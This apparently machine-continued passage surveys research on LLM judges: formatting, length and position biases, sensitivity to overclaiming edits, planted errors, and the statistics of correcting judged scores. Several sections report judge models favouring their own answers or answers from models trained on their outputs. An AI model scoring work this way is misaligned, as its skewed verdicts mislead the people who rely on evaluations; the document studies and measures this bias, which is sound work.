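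Reformatting tests vary much more in how far they change an answer. The mildest edits, in the RAND Corporation's open-source Judge Reliability Harness, change only blank lines, spaces and indentation. Separate tests in the library paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer. One language model makes the edits, another checks them, and a person can accept, correct or reject them.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none was reliable on everything. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges did worst on average after the whitespace edits. They did better on FORTRESS, a set covering threats to national security and public safety.

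These results are weak evidence of a formatting problem. Each test had ten items, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest paraphrase result, 40% on PERSUADE, has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 69%. The harness also compares the judge's score with the expected score, not with the judge's score before the edit. If the expected score is 5 and the judge gives the essay a 4 both with and without extra blank lines, the judge fails the test even though the edit had no effect. Near misses like this are common on a six-point scale, which may be why the judges seemed so sensitive to edits on the essays. The harness is still useful for generating edits, but testing invariance also requires running the judge on the unedited answers.

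Larger formatting changes affect verdicts more. Soumik compared answers in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists, with the same content in plain prose. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown. Position bias in the same study was at most 0.04. When Chen and colleagues added or removed formatting in single scientific sentences, only 2.9% of verdicts changed.

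The criterion probably explains much of this difference. A sentence with bold text makes the same scientific claim as one without, but a long answer with headings may be easier to use. If the judge's prompt asks for the more helpful answer, a mild preference for headings isn't clearly an error. Errors are easier to identify when the criterion is correctness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, formatted with typeset equations and labelled steps, with a correct one in plain text, and randomizes their order. A judge that picks the wrong solution has clearly made an error, because formatting has no bearing on correctness.

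Code gives equally clear cases, because renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) found that superficial features such as variable names, comments and formatting moved the scores given by every judge it tested, sometimes up and sometimes down. Having the judges write test cases before scoring didn't solve the problem.

Researchers have automated these tests since at least 2024, when *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues) used a language model to make edits for 12 suspected biases. A fixed list covers only biases that somebody has already thought of, so *BiasScope* (2026) has a language model search for new ones. The paper uses the results to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench on which even strong judges are wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. That error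 rate shows that the set is good at misleading judges, but it doesn't estimate how often they go wrong on ordinary answers.

### Why studies of length disagree

*Reliability without Validity* found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, and it advises people validating standard pairwise judges to stop emphasizing length bias. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, suggests the opposite. It used cases where people and judges disagreed to find features that might mislead judges. It then edited answers on which people and judges had agreed, and measured how much the judges' decisions shifted.

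According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. The averages for the other features were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. (The article's summary gives 28.6% as the average for all five, but their average is 16%.) In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

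| Source | Judges | Answers | Measure | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability without Validity* | 21 models | Unedited, from MT-Bench | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 |
| Soumik | Five models | Expanded versions | Preference for the longer answer | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| *Auditing the Judge* | GPT-4o | Edited to change their length | Share of verdicts reversed | 36.6% |

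A correlation between length and verdicts on unedited answers can't show whether length affects the verdicts, because longer answers may also differ in quality. Suppose a judge's preference between two answers is q + 0.5L, where q is the difference in quality and L is the difference in length, each with a standard deviation of 1. If longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between q and L, the judge's preference has no correlation with length, even though padding an answer would raise its chance of winning. Conversely, if longer answers are usually better, a judge that ignores length will seem to favour it.

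But confounding probably doesn't fully explain correlations this small. Surface features alone predict 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench, and the judges match those votes about 83% of the time. If people tend to vote for longer answers, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length. The values are also surprisingly small even for unrelated variables. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 (1/√2391), and all 21 values are around half of that or less.

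This suggests that opposite values may have cancelled out in the calculation. The audit tested every pair in both orders. If it recorded the winner by position but kept the original length difference after the swap, each pair would contribute two opposite values. The correlation would then be close to zero for any judge that chose the same answer in both orders, however strongly it favoured long answers. The paper's description isn't detailed enough to confirm this. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising the result beyond their one prompt and one measure of length.

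*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) did find a length effect in a different analysis of MT-Bench. It fitted a statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts that includes both length and position effects, and estimated a length coefficient of +0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). The judge's age can't explain the whole conflict between studies, though newer models might have less of this bias than GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.0009 in Norman and colleagues' audit but clearly preferred longer answers in Soumik's padding test.

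GPT-4o appears in all three studies in the table. Its correlation was 0.003 and its preference in the padding test was −0.04, but changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts. These results are compatible because the first two measures have a direction, so opposite effects cancel out, whereas the reversal rate counts every change. If changing the length shifted 18 of 100 verdicts toward the edited answers and 18 against them, the net preference would be zero and the reversal rate would be 36%. GPT-4o may therefore have no consistent preference for long answers but still often change its verdict when an answer is rewritten. Some of the reversals would probably have occurred on a rerun without any edit, and some rewrites may have changed the content.

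The edit tests are better evidence on whether length affects verdicts. They suggest that it still does for some recent judges, though the size and direction of the effect vary. Someone validating a judge should therefore run a padding test on that judge instead of relying on a general finding, and report both how many verdicts changed and in which direction.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts to pay for. When the two verdicts differ, a common rule is to call the pair a tie. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rule would turn 38% of JudgeBench pairs into ties, although every pair has one correct answer.

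Averaging the two verdicts has a less obvious cost. Liu and colleagues describe a judge's choice with this model:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ(s₁ − s₂) + β

Here s₁ and s₂ are the quality of the two answers, γ is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and β is its preference for the first position. If the quality term is 1 in favour of the better answer, a judge with no position bias chooses that answer 73% of the time. A judge with a β of 2.2 picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. With the same quality term of 1, it chooses the better answer 96% of the time when that answer comes first, but only 23% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, which removes the preference for the first position but makes the better answer's lead look much smaller than it does with an unbiased judge.

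For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's apparent response to quality is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs in which it picks the first answer minus the share in which it picks the second. For this judge, D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. A method that gives more weight to judges that respond strongly to quality would therefore undervalue this one.

Liu and colleagues address this by recording the order of the answers and estimating β along with the other parameters. On MT-Bench, this moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matches the human votes. The method can't correct a judge that picks the first answer nearly every time, because its verdicts contain almost no information about quality.

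Length-adjusted scoring works similarly. Liu and colleagues add a term for the difference in answer length to the statistical model, estimate how much it affects the judge, and then calculate the win rate with that effect set to zero. Suppose model X beats model Y in 65% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.62), and X's answers are one standard deviation longer. If the length effect is 0.30 per standard deviation, the adjusted log-odds are 0.32, and X's win rate falls to 58%.

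The adjustment assumes that length has no value in itself. If X's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the adjustment takes away credit that X earned. It also needs the answers' relative lengths to vary across pairs. If X's answers are always twice as long as Y's, no calculation based on those pairs can show whether X wins because of its length or because it is better. The regression in *Auditing the Judge*, which also leaves the judge unchanged, corrected only about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

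Other remedies change how the judge works. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) trains a second model to detect bias in a judge's verdict and give feedback, which the judge can use to revise the verdict. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, accuracy across eight judges rose by an average of 18.5% on test sets built to expose four biases. This adds the work of training and running the detector, and the gain on an ordinary benchmark could be much smaller.

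Soumik tested nine remedies. Agreement was highest, at 71.0%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash used a low-cost combination of them, at about $0.001 per verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same combination at about $0.015. The 1.5-point gap is too small to separate two judges on a few hundred items, but the cheaper judge did no worse. The benefit depended on the judge, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro weren't statistically significant.

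A remedy can also lower the flip rate without improving the judge. If a new instruction makes the judge declare a tie whenever it is uncertain, its verdicts will depend less on order and formatting, but it will also miss real differences. Anyone who adopts a remedy should therefore check that the judge still responds to edits that should change its verdict.

### Edits that should change the verdict

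Chen and colleagues' sensitivity test covers seven judges and four domains. A language model edits each scientific sentence to claim more than its evidence supports, and a model from another family checks that the facts are unchanged. The three annotators then decide whether either sentence overclaims, without knowing which is the original. An edit counts only if most of them agree that the edited sentence overclaims.

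This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones, which changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. The judges, which come from a third group of model families, graded the sentences on a scale. To turn the grades into verdicts, Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above. Without this rule, an erratic judge could look sensitive by changing its verdict often.

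At those cut-offs, the verdict changed after an average of about 5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945) and 32% of the edits that made a sentence overclaim (sensitivity 0.319). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the overclaiming edits and 8.3% of the harmless ones. The worst, Llama 4 Scout, changed its verdict after 9.3% of the overclaiming edits, not far above its 2% for harmless ones.

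One of the paper's examples is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, because the claim now covers places that nobody studied. Deleting "may" keeps the same scope but strengthens the commitment, because it turns a possible improvement into a definite one. Both changes take the claim beyond the evidence, so a judge that accepted the original should reject both versions.

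| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Present a single observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
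| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

On average, the judges responded to 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a difference of 12.1 points (interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges responded to scope edits more often, though for one the difference was only 0.3 points. The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference, since both types changed sentence length by a median of about 5%.

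The judges mostly missed the addition of "substantially", even though it puts a visible word into the sentence. They responded to the deletion of a condition more often than to two of the four scope edits. Both results fit poorly with the reasoning of Chen and colleagues, who expected before the experiment that judges would miss strength edits because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with nothing in it to notice.

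A different division of the edits fits the results slightly better. Dropping "in dry years" from a claim arguably also widens its scope, because the claim then covers wet years. If this edit moves to the scope group, the two remaining strength edits both change how definite or emphatic a sentence sounds, and judges missed those two most. Chen and colleagues report that a regrouping along these lines accounts for 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for their original division. However, they found this regrouping after seeing the results, and seven edit types are too few to establish which division is better.

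Judges may also detect a missing hedge but treat it as unimportant. An early version of the experiment used a language model to confirm that each edit made the claim broader. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time with a note that described the change but dismissed it as insignificant. Twelve notes from one model can't establish how the seven judges work. But if the judges do dismiss missing hedges in this way, stating in the prompt that "may reduce" and "reduces" are different claims might help more than using a stronger model.

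The sensitivity of 0.319 is specific to this test. Scientific claims suit the test because one word can change a sentence's meaning, and people can check whether it has. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 89% of the meaningful edits. But many judges never have to assess hedging, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" might still catch a wrong number or a bug. The seven judges were also mostly small, cheap models, and all the sentences were in English.

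The judges may have understood some of the edits they are counted as missing. A judge can lower its grade after an edit, but its verdict changes only if the grade crosses the cut-off. The judges also appear to have graded the sentences one at a time, which is harder than comparing them side by side, as the annotators did. The invariance of 0.945 is probably too favourable, because the test excluded all edits that added length. The abstract reports that asking for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the paper's results section lists that experiment as not yet done.

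### Planted errors

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured a judge's sensitivity before. Measuring it together with invariance may be new, but judges had already been tested with planted errors. According to Dev and colleagues, the 2024 FBI benchmark used answers that had been deliberately damaged in their facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction-following. The judges of the time often failed to notice the drop in quality.

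Newer judges do well when the damage is obvious, as with the truncated answers in Soumik's test. But most judges missed most of the much smaller edits in Chen and colleagues' test, so a test with only obvious errors would make the newer judges look more sensitive than they are. The planted errors should therefore be about as subtle as the ones the judge has to catch in use.

Dev and colleagues planted violations in longer texts, transcripts of AI agents working through harmful multi-step tasks. One language model planned the changes, and another edited the agent's messages so that the transcript broke the rules in the judge's rubric. A person then revised 14 of the 16 transcripts, largely because safety training made it hard for the editing model to write realistic violations. In a second set of 16, the edits made the transcripts satisfy the rubric instead.

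| Judge | Planted violations judged correctly | Compliant transcripts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four compliant transcripts. A test set with only violations would have hidden Gemini's false alarms and made it look as good as GPT-4o. The ranking is uncertain because the 95% interval for Claude's 11 out of 16 (about 44% to 86%) overlaps widely with the interval for 14 out of 16 (64% to 97%). Choosing between these judges would take many more transcripts.

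## Testing for self-preference and for errors that judges share

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, is hard to test for. Researchers can edit an answer to see how a judge responds to its length, format or content, but they can't change who wrote it. They have to compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers, and the two sets of answers may differ in quality.

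### When a judge deserves its own high score

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng compared the scores that judges gave their own news summaries with those they gave other models' summaries. They found that self-preference was correlated with the ability to recognise one's own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that early tests did not check these preferences against the actual quality of the answers, since a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should score its own higher.

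Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer over a rival's as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

Here d is how much better the judge's answer is than the other answer, and b is the judge's bias towards its own. A judge picks its own answer 70% of the time if d = 0.85 and b = 0, but also if d = 0 and b = 0.85, so the win rate alone can't separate quality from bias. The study therefore subtracts the win rate that a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) gives the same answers, using the panel as a stand-in for an unbiased judge.

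Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, lower than the 54.5% the panel gave them. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the panel's would suggest that Qwen favours itself.

By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones. The score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. But a weak judge can get a high score without preferring its own answers. Suppose a tiny model deserves to win 5% of its comparisons with a much better one. If it picks winners at random, it gives itself 50% of the wins on average and scores about 45 points.

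Very small scores are also hard to interpret. On 100 questions that people also judged, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66%, while people gave it 63%, so the panel verdicts used as the standard may be off by a few points.

### Separating bias from guesswork

One way to avoid relying on a panel is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of cases.

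Both figures can be true because the model is rarely wrong. For example, it might answer 95 of 100 such questions correctly and vote for its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five. About 96% of its votes for itself would then be correct (95 of 99), but it would misjudge 80% of its own errors (four of five).

Even the 86% isn't a clean measure of self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may find any wrong answer to it convincing. Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking again:

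excess = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

When Roytburg and colleagues reran the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and for other models' wrong answers with 34.1%. The excess of 20 points is the part that can count as self-preference, although it rests on only 20 questions. (The rerun averages probabilities instead of counting final verdicts, so the 54.1% isn't comparable with the 86%.)

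They also reran the open-ended questions from *Beyond the Surface*, using the answers and preferences released with that study. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
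| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model picks the worse answer about half the time, regardless of who wrote it. It is choosing at random, which probably explains most of its 41.7 points in the original study.

Roytburg and colleagues report that 51% of examples from four earlier studies remain statistically significant after this control. An "example" seems to be a test of one judge on one dataset, since 28 of the 54 tests in their table are significant at the 5% level. None of the 28 comes from the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summaries. In that rerun, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. GPT-5 decided which summary was worse.

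The paper also attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' difficulty with the questions, which makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. The figure matches the simple average of the reductions in the table, excluding the news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100% from judges that voted against themselves, which offset the bias of the others. In the 28 tests that stayed significant, the average reduction is about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the original rate.

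A judge might still favour its own wrong answer because it would repeat the mistake, even if it has no preference for its own writing. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only answers from other models that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. The findings were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the excess.

### Human ratings and pairs of equal quality

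For open-ended answers, human ratings can take the place of an answer key. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained people rate each one, and fitted a regression that in simplified form is

judge's score = leniency + k × human score + s (if the answer is its own) + f (if a model from the same family wrote it)

The leniency term accounts for judges that score everything higher than people do, and k measures how closely a judge follows the human ratings. If two answers have the same human score and the judge scores its own answer 0.02 higher than the other, then s = 0.02. The coefficient f measures family preference, such as a GPT judge favouring another GPT model.

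GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so the differences between models were small too. The average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

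This method depends on how well the human ratings measure quality. If they miss part of the difference between models, some of that difference is included in s, which inflates s for the models that write the best answers. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, although skewed labels lower alpha and all three raters agreed 81% of the time. The two judges flagged for self-preference are also among the strongest in the study. Replacing the human ratings with scores from judges in an unrelated family gave similar results, which makes it less likely that quality differences missed by the raters explain the apparent self-preference.

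*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the adjustment by comparing only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a ten-point scale to score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against an equal one twice, with the order swapped, and was counted as preferring its own answer only if it picked it both times. The baseline was how often the model picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

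LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated one in 43.4%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked them in 19.3% and 42.2% of pairs, respectively, a bias of −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'.

A self-preference result near zero doesn't guarantee that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs and the designated one in 0.7%, so its verdict almost always changed with the order. Yang and colleagues therefore gave every judge 100 pairs with a clear difference in quality, and 13 of the 20 judges got at least 80 right. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between.

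The method's weak point is that it treats two answers as equal in quality when their scores are close. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap that the method ignores, so some of the "equal" pairs must have differed in quality. When three experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, their groupings matched the method's on 79.8% of pairs.

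### Are stronger models more biased?

| Source | How it controls for quality | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Surface* | A panel of three other models | Less bias |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Known answers | More self-preference, mostly deserved, but more stubborn when wrong |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human ratings | Clear bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, little in older Claude models |
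| Roytburg and colleagues | Other models' equally bad answers | More bias in larger models on several tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs with nearly equal scores | No clear relation |

Accounting for guessing removes much of the conflict between the first and fourth rows. In the Qwen figures above, larger judges vote for their own worse answers less often, but the excess over their votes for other models' worse answers grows. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of those mistakes favour themselves. Roytburg and colleagues cite *Beyond the Surface* as finding more self-preference in larger models. *Beyond the Surface* reported the opposite, although the analysis of its data by Roytburg and colleagues does show more self-preference in larger models.

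A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will favour itself. On general knowledge questions, the excess rose from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen judge to 19.3 for the largest, and from −12.6 for the smallest Llama judge to 23.3 for the newest large one. But in mathematics, all four Llama judges had a negative excess. Most of these models also date from 2024. The newer and more varied set in Yang and colleagues includes strong judges with large biases in both directions.

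### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model, and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this raises the student's score when the judge is the teacher or a related model.

"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" measures how much a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of a small model were trained on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged these students against each other on two benchmarks. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%,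 and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score averages this percentage over the two students, so it is 0 if both judges agree on the win rates.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order. The score was large only when Gemini was one of the two judges. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each could favour its own student and the other's equally, and the score would not detect this bias.

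The effect weakened as the judge became a more distant relative of the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series | 2.8% |

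The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which the effect vanished. Training students to share the teacher's preferences between answers, instead of imitating its answers, reduced the score to 5.2%.

The judges recognised their students' answers at around chance level or below. However, a small classifier trained for the task was right 82.4% of the time when identifying which of three students had written an answer. The text therefore contains traces of the teacher, which can influence a judge even when it can't identify their source.

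The size of this effect on public leaderboards is less certain. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes. Three models are too few to establish a general effect. The larger practical problem is that developers rarely disclose their training data, so someone choosing a judge often can't tell which of the evaluated models were trained on that judge's outputs.

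### Hiding the author and other remedies

Most judge prompts already leave out the models' names, but a judge can still respond to a familiar style. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study that hid the names, found that three of five judges still favoured their own provider's models more than human voters did.

Rewriting the answers hides more about who wrote them. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style. The bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Some of this drop may have a cause other than hiding the author. If a strong model improves the weaker of two answers while rewriting it, the panel's win rate moves towards 50%, and a judge that guesses gets a lower bias score without having changed. The study found that rewriting changed the answers'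 meaning little, but that doesn't show that their quality stayed the same.

Attempts to reduce preference leakage have had mixed results. Removing the distinctive style from the answers cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Changing the wording alone lowered the second pair's score only to 18.2%. In a separate test on comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4 judged answers from its own student models, and Li and colleagues measured how much more often its mistakes favoured a student than a rival. Paraphrasing barely changed this figure (17.8 before, 18.7 after), but a calibration method that adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

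Hiding which model wrote an answer can reduce self-preference only in a judge that has it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested synonym replacement and paraphrasing as disguises for reading-comprehension answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the setup with their control, two of the three judges showed no excess preference for their own worse answers. A drop in those two judges' votes for themselves would therefore be weak evidence about whether the disguise works.

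Rewriting also has a drawback, because the judge no longer sees the answer a user would get. This is harmless if the judge is checking whether a calculation is correct. In a benchmark of writing quality, however, rewriting removes part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and adds the rewriting model's style to every answer.

Changes to the judge's prompt have had uneven results too. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having the judge reason at length before its verdict made it less likely to choose its own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges often became more biased. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four models, but the reduction was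 69.9% in one model and averaged much less in the other three.

### Twelve judges and one voter

Judges can also share a preference unrelated to which model wrote the answer. On 30 September 2026, the Arena Team, which runs the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, published an analysis in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. According to Han and Kim, it found that most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models, and that the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

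It is tempting to conclude that the twelve judges were wrong in about 40% of those battles. But each battle has a single vote from a single visitor, who may have had an unusual taste or clicked carelessly. Suppose the judges choose the answer that most people would prefer with probability q, and one voter does so with probability v. If their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

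If a single vote matches the majority with probability v = 0.8, then 60.6% agreement between the judges and the votes means that the judges match the majority in 68% of battles. If v is 0.65, they match it in 85%, and if v is 0.606, they match it every time. We can't tell which case holds from one vote per battle, but we could from several votes on even a few hundred of the unanimous battles.

The result does show that unanimity among judges is weak evidence about what a given user will prefer. If twelve judges made independent errors and each was right 70% of the time, they would almost never all choose the wrong answer, so a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be right. The Arena battles give no reason to trust real judges' unanimous verdicts that much.

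### How many judges a panel is worth

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of one judge, to reduce the effect of any single model's bias. If one of nine judges favours its own answers by 18 points and the other eight have no such bias, it adds only 2 points to the panel's average. A panel works well against self-preference because each judge favours a different model, but it works less well against errors that the judges share.

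The usual way to measure the loss is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors of the same size and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 2.2, and no number of them could exceed 1/r, or 2.3. The formula applies to averaged scores, so it is only a rough guide for majority votes.

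Han and Kim report that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found strongly correlated errors among panel members deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. The majority vote of Han and Kim's own five judges also did no better than their best judge.

A panel can be less accurate than its best member even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. When the two weaker judges outvote the stronger one, they are wrong more often than they are right.

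Faulty reference labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose each judge is wrong on a random 10% of items, independently of the others, and 10% of the labels are also wrong. When a label is wrong, most judges answer correctly and are therefore marked wrong together. The apparent correlation between two judges' errors is then 0.39, although the true correlation is zero, and the formula would count nine independent judges as only 2.2. Sentence-inference datasets are known to contain items on which people disagree, so some of the correlation in Kohli's study may come from the labels. Researchers should therefore calculate r on items where several people gave the same label.

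The same problem affects studies that use a panel to define quality. If the three models that produced the scores in *Beyond the Surface* all give higher scores to a certain style, that style counts as quality, and a judge that doesn't favor it looks biased.

If no human labels are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families. It makes sense to also exclude each judge from comparisons that involve its own family or a model known to be distilled from it, which only requires that enough judges remain for every comparison. This doesn't remove a bias that the remaining judges share, and detecting one requires some labels from outside the panel.

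## Correcting judged scores with a small set of human labels

If people label a sample of the answers a judge has scored, researchers can estimate how much the judge's errors distort the overall score and adjust for it. The adjustment changes the overall score without revealing which verdicts are wrong, and it adds uncertainty that the raw score doesn't reflect.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Write g for the true share of good answers, a for the judge's false-accept rate and r for its false-reject rate. The judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

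p = (1 − r)g + a(1 − g)

Solving for g gives the correction:

g = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

The corrected pass rate is (p − a) / (1 − a − r), where p is the judge's pass rate, a is the share of bad answers it accepts and r is the share of good answers it rejects. The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers, accepts 95% of good ones and rejects 80% of bad ones. Then a = 0.20, r = 0.05 and J = 0.75, so the corrected pass rate is 0.50 / 0.75 = 66.7%. At that rate, about 667 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes about 633 of them and 67 of the 333 bad ones, which adds up to the 700 it passed.

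The raw score is only 3.3 points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel. For this judge, they would cancel completely if 80% of the answers were good. The raw score is too high below that level and too low above it, so a model with 95% good answers would get about 91%.

### How wide the interval gets

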